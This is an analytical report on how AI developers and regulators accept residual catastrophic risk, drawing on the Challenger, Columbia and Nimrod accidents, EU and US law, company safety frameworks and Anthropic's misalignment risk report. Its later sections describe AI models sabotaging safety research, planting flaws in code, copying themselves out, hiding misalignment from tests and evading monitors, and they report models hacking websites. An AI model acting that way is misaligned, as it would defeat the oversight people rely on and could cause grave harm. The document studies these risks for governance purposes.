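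A sentencing statement covers the whole case. Each accepted doubt also needs its own record, which might look like this for the capability example:

| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| The doubt, worded so that it is either true or false | The model can guide a novice through the attack, although the evaluators could not get it to |
| The estimate and its basis | A 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident killing 100 people, from expert judgement; assumes that the identity checks work |
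| Other risks already accepted | Two doubts that together add 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Measures rejected, and why | A team to read suspicious requests; it would cost £500,000 a year and prevent deaths worth £20,000 |
| Who signed, who agreed and who objected | The chief executive signed and the head of safety agreed; one evaluator objected, with reasons attached |
| Expiry | Six months after release |
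| Triggers for an earlier review | The model completes a step that the evaluators thought was beyond it; someone gets past the identity checks; the developer gives the model new tools |

Most of these entries have a counterpart in NASA's rules. NASA asks for the assumptions, the total risk, the reasons for acceptance and the signatures, and also for the alternatives the manager considered. In the example, a record of the alternatives would show a later reader that the developer counted only deaths, and not the other damage, when it rejected the review team.

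The expiry date is stricter than NASA's rule because the approval would end if nobody reviewed it. NASA requires managers to set how often the assumptions behind an acceptance must be checked, but the acceptance seems to stand even if nobody checks them.

The choice of trigger matters at least as much. An attack would be a useless trigger, because it would reopen the decision only after people had died. The developer needs to watch for earlier signs that the system's behavior doesn't match the assumptions in the record.

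### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A pair of rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the problem to the joint's faulty design.

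NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had designed the joint so that hot gas would never touch the rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. A NASA engineer wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and a 1979 memo to the chief engineer for the motor repeated the objection. The inquiry found no reply. In 1980 NASA listed the joint as having a backup because it had two rings, but wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second would seal once the pressure passed 40% of its expected maximum. NASA did not correct the listing until December 1982, after five flights.

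Gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981. Managers did not mention the damage at the top-level review before the next launch. As more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman examined one of the officials' arguments for continuing to fly. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when someone cut it one full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. Officials also used a formula to predict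 the erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice as large as it predicted.

Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 for each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel rockets.

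The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight, but this record could not settle the dispute. If the chance of a loss on each flight was 1 in 100, the probability of 24 safe flights was 0.99^24, or about 79%. If the chance was the managers' 1 in 100,000, 24 safe flights were almost certain. The record therefore favoured the managers' figure by less than 1.3 to 1. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

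Bloomfield and Rushby cite Challenger as a case in which managers trusted unjustifiably precise numbers over their engineers' concerns. Feynman's account suggests a slightly different problem, which is that the managers' number had no sound calculation behind it. NASA defended its low figure partly by saying that it relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities for crewed flights, but the engineers judged the risk to be far higher. Such a number is worse than a calculation with uncertain inputs because there is nothing to check.

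Review had already failed before the bad estimate was made. The design did not allow for any damage to a ring, so damage should have reopened the decision in 1981. Instead, each flight that survived some damage became a reason to accept the same damage again. An AI developer could make the same mistake if a model kept trying to get around its restrictions in testing and a monitor stopped it every time. The developer might count those tests as proof that the monitor works, when they also show that the model is not behaving as the safety case assumed.

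The people with the most authority were also told too little. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA imposed a "launch constraint" in July 1985 after an inspection found erosion of a backup ring in another joint. The constraint should have stopped flights until the problem was dealt with, but managers waived it for six flights in a row. The night before the accident, Thiokol engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the rings. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall centre, recounts that company executives and Marshall managers rejected calls for a delay. The inquiry concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had failed to inform senior shuttle officials of the hazard. No one had thought to invite a safety representative to that night's discussion, the Presidential Commission reports in *The Silent Safety Program*.

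### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had images.

The original design requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle. But shuttles kept returning with damage that NASA could repair, and managers came to see the strikes as an accepted risk and a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece came off a part of the tank that had shed foam before and dented a booster. NASA had treated the earlier known losses from that spot as anomalies, which required a formal resolution. This time managers only asked for a study, and two more shuttle missions, the second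 of them Columbia's last, flew before anyone finished it.

Review failed here as it had with the O-rings. Once foam strikes had the standing label "accepted risk", a larger piece of foam did not prompt a new decision. The experience that made small strikes seem tolerable was weak evidence about large ones, so a rule requiring a new decision based on the size of the foam might have helped.

NASA had another chance to assess the danger while Columbia was in orbit. Engineers who had seen the strike on film wanted military images of the wing, but managers stopped the requests. The engineers estimated the damage with a tool based on tests with pieces hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the wing. The board observed that engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Without the images, the engineers could not prove that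 it was unsafe.

Hyde and colleagues recount that the board recommended an independent technical authority responsible for all safety waivers, which led to NASA's present system. NASA first planned to use specially appointed "warrant holders", then moved to delegating authority through its existing engineering and safety departments. These departments have separate funding and reporting lines from the projects, but both still answer to the head of NASA.

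### Nimrod

Nimrod XV230, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, is especially relevant to AI developers because the aircraft had a safety case, which its makers had finished the year before the fire.

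BAE Systems had prepared the case for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the job was complete and did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ supported the work without having read the reports properly. The project team, which had given the task to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, approved the result.

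The team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself. It rated the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 as "tolerable" because it considered a fire improbable. The evidence did not support this, since fuel leaks were a known problem on the ageing fleet. Haddon-Cave thought everyone involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they already assumed the Nimrod was safe after more than 30 years of flying.

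The record was already inadequate before anyone considered whether to accept the risk. Its open hazards were unfinished work that no one with authority had decided to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby's completeness rule would have required the assessors to send the case back. A count of open hazards on the first page would probably have helped more than any refinement of the risk estimates, because the signatories could not then have claimed to believe that the work was finished.

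The exercise of authority failed as well, because three organisations approved the case but each seems to have relied on the others to check it. Extra signatures add protection only if each signatory has to do some independent work. A sentencing statement would at least have made the case harder to sign, because QinetiQ's assessor would have had to claim to understand reports they had not properly read.

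### Accepting risks for other people

None of the managers who accepted these risks was aboard with the crews, and they had budgets and deadlines to meet. Even an honest manager can find an argument for flying more convincing when a delay would certainly cause problems and an accident probably won't happen.

An AI developer has a similar conflict of interest. In the capability example, removing the remaining risk would be worth £520,000 a year to society, counting deaths and other damage. Suppose a safeguard could remove that risk for £200,000 a year, but the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the cost of any incident. The safeguard would save the developer only £52,000 a year, so a developer that considered only its own money would refuse it, even though it would be worth more than twice its price to society.

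NASA's requirement for consent addresses this conflict. It works fairly well for astronauts, who are few, understand spaceflight and volunteer for it, but anyone could be a victim of an AI-assisted attack. For risks to the general public, consent comes from NASA's Administrator, a public official appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The head of an AI company has no comparable standing to consent for strangers.

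Asking customers would not solve the problem, even though the military rules call for a "user representative". A soldier who uses a weapon is also in danger if it malfunctions, but many of the people put at risk by a general-purpose AI model are not its customers. Customers get most of the benefit, so their representative might well argue for an earlier release.

An independent regulator can represent those people, at least in principle. It doesn't profit from a release and can refuse permission for one, whereas the outside evaluators that AI companies invite can usually only report what they find. A regulator that receives records from every developer can also add up their risks. If five developers each accept the same small doubt, they may not notice the combined risk.

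After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying. The authority is part of the Ministry of Defence but separate from the teams that buy and operate aircraft. Its rules make named senior officers, called duty holders, personally accountable for risks to life from the aircraft they operate. This makes it less likely that no one is clearly responsible when several organisations are involved, as happened with the Nimrod.

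QinetiQ's role shows that formal independence is not enough. A regulator also needs the expertise and information to disagree with the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration had legal power over Boeing but delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would be at a similar disadvantage if only developers had the models, computing power and staff needed for testing.

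Regulators also make decisions whose harms fall on others. A regulator gets the blame for allowing an accident but seldom for delaying a useful system, so it may be too cautious where a company is too bold. It should therefore also have to record its reasons, including the benefits it expects people to lose when it refuses permission.

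## What AI law and company policies say about acceptable risk

A regulator would need a standard to judge against before it could refuse a risk that an AI developer had accepted. By late 2026, the European Union, California and New York had not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and neither had Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind in their published safety policies. The EU comes closest by requiring developers who follow its code of practice to define acceptable risk themselves, justify the definition and keep to it.

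### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those serious enough to affect the public across the EU. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

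Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies the systemic risks, estimates the probability and severity of each, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate" or "critical".

To make the decision, the developer divides each risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined at least partly by what the model can do. They are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The developer must also explain why using the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable.

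Under the code, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the code and Californian law. The framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the top tier can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had this ability. OpenAI would therefore need a fourth tier. A developer can keep adding tiers as its models improve, so reaching the top one does not by itself rule out release.

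The code's "safety margin" matters most for unresolved doubts. When developers compare a risk with their criteria, they must leave room for three kinds of uncertainty:

- the risk may change, for instance because the model gains abilities after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for instance because evaluators failed to draw out everything the model can do;
- the safeguards may not work, for instance because someone gets around them.

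Several open defeaters from the cyber case would fit this list. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a dangerous tier at 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and its evaluators think attackers with better tools could raise a model's score by 15 points. With a 15-point margin, the developer would treat any model scoring 45% or more as having reached the tier. A model that scored 50% would then need stronger safeguards, although no test had shown it to be dangerous. OpenAI follows a similar practice, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

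The code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not give a size. In the example, the margin is adequate only if 15 points is the right allowance. Some doubts also cannot be expressed in test points, such as the worry that staff under pressure will not follow the shutdown procedure.

A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. Where necessary, it must also withhold, withdraw or recall the model, or restrict its use. The acceptance rules do not mention benefits, so a developer that wanted to justify a high risk by the model's benefits would have to include that reasoning in its criteria and defend it.

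The developer then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify accepting the risk, describe the safety margins, state which foreseeable conditions would undermine the justification, and explain how the developer made the decision and whether outsiders had any influence. These requirements cover much of what a good record of an accepted doubt should contain.

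The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. But the AI Act lets the Commission demand that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act scheduled the Commission's power to impose fines to begin in August 2026. The Commission can therefore overrule a developer's decision to accept a risk, at least after release. But without a common limit on acceptable risk, it would have to show that the developer's own criteria were inadequate or that the developer had misapplied them.

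### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it:

- sets thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
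- applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house;
- uses outside assessors;
- manages risks from its own internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

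The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and attacks with biological weapons. The two figures set how large a harm must be for the law to cover it, but they don't set an acceptable probability for such a harm. In the capability example, an incident would kill 100 people, so it is large enough to count. It is unclear whether a yearly chance of 5 in 10,000 is "material". If it is, the company must assess and disclose the risk but need not reduce it to any particular level.

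OpenAI's two policies show that these figures have little to do with what risk is acceptable. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, uses a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither document gives a probability above which such harm would be unacceptable.

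Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. In the meantime, a company must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

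Because the law makes companies' promises enforceable but doesn't require them to be demanding, companies have a reason to be vague. A developer that promised to keep the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack below 1 in 10,000 could face a penalty for breaking its promise. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards.

New York nearly went further and limited the risk that developers could accept. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Like Britain's "reasonably practicable" standard, this limit was not numerical, but the state could have argued in court that a developer had accepted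 too much risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It does not set a level of acceptable risk either. Singer and colleagues report that Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53.

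### The tests in three company policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. They could define that point by a model's capabilities instead of an estimate of risk, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so.

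| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), under revision | Frontier Safety Framework, third version (September 2025) |
| Trigger | Thresholds of capability or use | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds | "Critical capability levels" |
| Test for going ahead | Benefits justify the risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The company assesses the remaining risk as acceptable |
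| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
| May competitors' conduct count? | Yes, with extra approval and disclosure | Yes, on three conditions | Yes, in its 2025 wording |

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version in 2023 specified the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

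Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic principle.

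Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are closer to a risk test than capability thresholds usually are. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that small groups will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This standard takes safeguards into account, but "significantly" could mean a 5% increase in likelihood or a tenfold one.

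Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether and why the benefits justify that risk. This approach resembles the test for medical devices, although the benefits of a general-purpose model are much harder to measure.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. At least 200 employees see the full report. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

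OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Company leaders can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the policy isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't say what level of assurance OpenAI requires. That seems right, because two people could agree on every fact about a safeguard and still disagree about whether it was sufficient.

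The wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". To write one, OpenAI would need to state a top claim, and so define "sufficiently" more exactly.

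Google DeepMind's framework is similar. It defines capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company must judge the risk acceptable, and, as with the other frameworks, the company itself decides what counts as acceptable.

### When competitors' conduct counts

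All three companies leave room to argue that a risk is acceptable partly because others are already imposing it. Anthropic calls this "marginal risk analysis". If it plays a major role in a decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. If Anthropic also considers the industry's overall risk high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

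OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its decision to adopt its framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

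The EU code makes one comparable allowance. It does not require a developer to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

The reasoning is sound for a single developer but can fail for the industry. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with weak safeguards, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 as long as any of the models is available. If one company withdraws its model, attackers switch to another, and the chance stays the same. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing, although together the five are responsible for the whole risk. All five models would therefore pass a test of each company's contribution, but a limit on total risk would reveal the problem.

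Anthropic tries to avoid this outcome with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in developing a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But neither promise applies if one close competitor has poor safeguards, which is probably the most likely situation in a race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it.

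### Why a capability threshold is not a risk limit

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how well the safeguards work and how much harm follows. For example, one model might be over the threshold because it can guide a novice through an attack that would kill 100 people, but have strong safeguards. Another might fall just short of the threshold but pose more risk because its developer has released it to everyone without safeguards.

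| | Over the threshold, with safeguards | Under the threshold, without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People a year who try to use the model for the attack | 2 | 20 |
| Share of them whom the safeguards fail to stop | 1% | 100% |
| Increase in the chance of success for each person not stopped | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Extra attacks expected per year | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The model under the threshold carries 100 times the risk of the one over it. If the limit is the British figure for accidents that kill 100 people, 1 in 10,000 a year, the model over the threshold has ten times the acceptable risk and the model under it has a thousand times. Yet a policy that relied on the threshold alone would let the developer of the riskier model release it without safeguards, and might allow the other model's release because its safeguards were strong.

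Risk can also rise when a model's capability and safeguards stay the same. If ten times as many people tried to misuse the first model, its risk would be ten times higher.

In practice, crossing a threshold calls for more safeguards instead of forbidding release. In the same article, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. OpenAI's framework requires it to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the threshold can cause a delay. But once OpenAI has specified them, someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough, because the threshold does not set how much is acceptable.

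A threshold also works only if the developer knows whether the model has crossed it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Developers still have a good reason to use capability thresholds. They can test a model's abilities before release, but they have to guess how many people will try to misuse it.

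### Whether anyone should set a number

Some researchers have proposed limits on the risk itself. Buhl and colleagues, for example, proposed a limit of one in ten million per year for an event killing at least 1,000 people. Commenting on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted developers to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of AI was no more than one in a hundred million. He compared this to the standard for nuclear reactors. If losing control killed all eight billion people alive, that limit would allow an average of 80 deaths a year.

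A numerical limit applies equally to capable and weak models, and it takes account of safeguards and of who has access. Regulators can also use it to compare developers on a common scale. Perhaps its greatest advantage is that it can be set before anyone has estimated the risk of a particular model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* places the choice of risk criteria in the planning stage, before the analysis. A developer that decides what is acceptable only after seeing the estimate can easily choose a level its model already meets.

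A risk limit is only as useful as the estimates compared with it, and estimates of AI risk can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Space Shuttle managers also had a risk estimate that was far too low. A developer under pressure could meet the limit by adjusting one doubtful input, such as the number of attackers.

For this reason, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended a compromise. Companies would decide how much risk is too much, use that figure to help set their capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A framework by Campos and colleagues (2025), which *Open Problems* describes as adapted from nuclear power and aviation, also starts from a tolerable level of risk. The developer then works out what safeguards are needed at each capability level to keep risk within that limit.

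The conversion might go as follows. Suppose the limit for the attack that kills 100 people is 1 in 10,000 a year and the developer expects 20 attempts. Without safeguards, the model may raise each attacker's chance of success by at most

0.0001 ÷ 20 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

If safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, the figure becomes 1 in 2,000. The developer would then look for a test result that corresponds to each figure. Evaluators could use those results without estimating the risk again for every model, and anyone who disagreed with a threshold could see how it was derived.

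The uncertainty remains. If there are actually 200 attempts a year, a model exactly at either threshold carries ten times the permitted risk. The mistake may also be harder to notice, because staff see only a test score. The compromise is a clear improvement on a threshold with no stated basis, but the developer has to publish the assumptions and recalculate when they change. It helps least with doubts about attacks nobody has imagined, because there is no number of attempts to put into the formula.

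Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk limits. How many deaths to risk for a useful technology is a question of values, which engineers have no special authority to answer, and developers have a conflict of interest. These objections to letting companies set the limits apply even if the companies' risk estimates are good. People who would live with the risk could speak at the inquiry that led to Britain's tolerability framework.

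A public limit would also have to cover the whole industry. If society were willing to accept a total yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and each of ten developers adopted that figure as its limit, the total could reach 1 in 1,000. Someone would have to divide the allowance among developers, as aviation authorities divide theirs among the ways an aircraft can fail. Companies would struggle to agree on this themselves, since each would want a larger share and newcomers would need some too. A national regulator could divide the allowance only among the models it controls, but an attack might come from a model developed anywhere.

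Whenever a company releases a model, it accepts some level of risk on society's behalf, even if it never states a number. Words like "sufficiently" only make that level harder to see. A company could publish a provisional figure with its reasoning, while acknowledging that a legislature or regulator should make the final decision. Outsiders could then challenge a specific figure. But under laws like SB 53, the first company to publish one might expose itself to penalties that its vaguer competitors would avoid. Lawmakers could remove that disadvantage by requiring every large developer to state a figure.

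## How AI developers have accepted remaining risk in published reports

No law yet requires AI developers to state how much risk they accept, but some have published their reasons for going ahead. The fullest example is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers the company's models up to 15 July. These include "Model 2", which is slightly more capable than Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company would keep Model 2 in-house but was not slowing development broadly. Part of the risk Anthropic accepted in August therefore came from its own use of an unreleased model.

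Anthropic rated several threats separately. Its section on misalignment most resembles a safety case, with definitions, eight numbered claims and a list of limitations.

### The argument about misalignment

The threat is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation deliberately tampers with its systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Honest mistakes and careless code do not count. Anthropic lists eight ways such tampering could happen. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general or undermine particular projects. It could plant flaws in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

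Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour, after safeguards. It then divides the total. Claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the threat well enough. For misalignment that arises naturally and follows one of those pathways, the expected harm is

chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

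Anthropic applies this to three kinds of misalignment, two of which are "pervasive" and "context-dependent." Pervasive misalignment appears in a wide range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
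| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm: low (Claim 4) | Rated together with chance | Low (Claim 5) |

Much of Anthropic's argument depends on Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on their behaviour. Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment in its models, and if they could not have hidden it, it probably isn't there. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

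Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four kinds of evidence, and concludes from them that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each suggest that it is "unlikely". The other two each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely": experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to misbehave, and a review of how Anthropic trained the current models.

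It leaves four limitations open:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

In a safety case, these doubts would be open defeaters. The doubt about covert capabilities challenges Claim 1 directly. Sudden change would weaken the inference from earlier models to new ones, and if models recognise tests, good results in those tests are weaker evidence.

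Claim 7 is a side condition that the list of eight pathways is complete. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the list good but thinks this is the wrong way to use it. Anthropic knew the eight pathways while it was preparing its defences, so good answers to those eight are little evidence of how it would cope with a ninth. Mowshowitz also objects to leaving out incidental harm, since much of what went wrong at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face was incidental. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had made a similar objection about accidents.

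Anthropic argues that the risk from natural misalignment along the eight pathways is very low, but it rated the overall risk "low", one step higher, because it had become less certain. According to Axios, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but points out that Claim 8 would have required it even without the added uncertainty. If the risk from engineered misalignment is low, a total that includes it can't be very low.

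### What the words can hide

In early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and gave it a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. President Kennedy never saw those odds. He approved the invasion, and Cuban forces defeated it within three days. He might have approved it even if he had seen the odds, but he would have known how much risk he was accepting. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter's view that different readings of the phrase contributed to the failure.

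The Joint Chiefs used one vague phrase about one event, but Anthropic has to combine several such phrases, which can't be multiplied the way numerical probabilities can. Part of Claim 5 concerns reversible harm from the models' use inside the company. In outline, a model that did such harm would likely try many times, many of the attempts would likely happen where Anthropic was looking, Anthropic would likely notice at least one, and it would then likely limit the damage. Anthropic concludes that the harm is "likely to be mitigated".

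| Chance of each step, if the earlier ones succeed | Chance that all four succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 81% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 24% |

Two people could agree that every step in an argument is likely and still disagree about whether its conclusion is likely. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. He writes that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

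In Claim 3 the words get stronger as the argument goes up, which is reasonable if the four supports are independent. Suppose that "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. Under the formula for diverse support, the remaining doubt is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0009,

or about 1 in 1,100. But the evidence from earlier models and from tests is worth much less if models can hide misalignment. If there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, and those two supports would then count for nothing, the doubt becomes

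0.9 × 0.0009 + 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 in 100. If all four supports tend to fail together, it could be as high as 1 in 10. "Very unlikely" could describe any of these figures, though a decision-maker should treat them very differently.

The ratings have also been hard to follow from one document to the next. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. In the system card for Mythos 5, its public description of the model and its tests, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low", so someone who read only that document would have thought that nothing had changed. In its August report, Anthropic announced that it had raised the rating from very low to low, but readers could not tell from the report how much the risk had increased.

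### How complete the August decision was

In a full acceptance, a developer would estimate the risk from each open doubt, add up those risks, compare the total with a limit and name the person accountable for the result. Anthropic did some of this.

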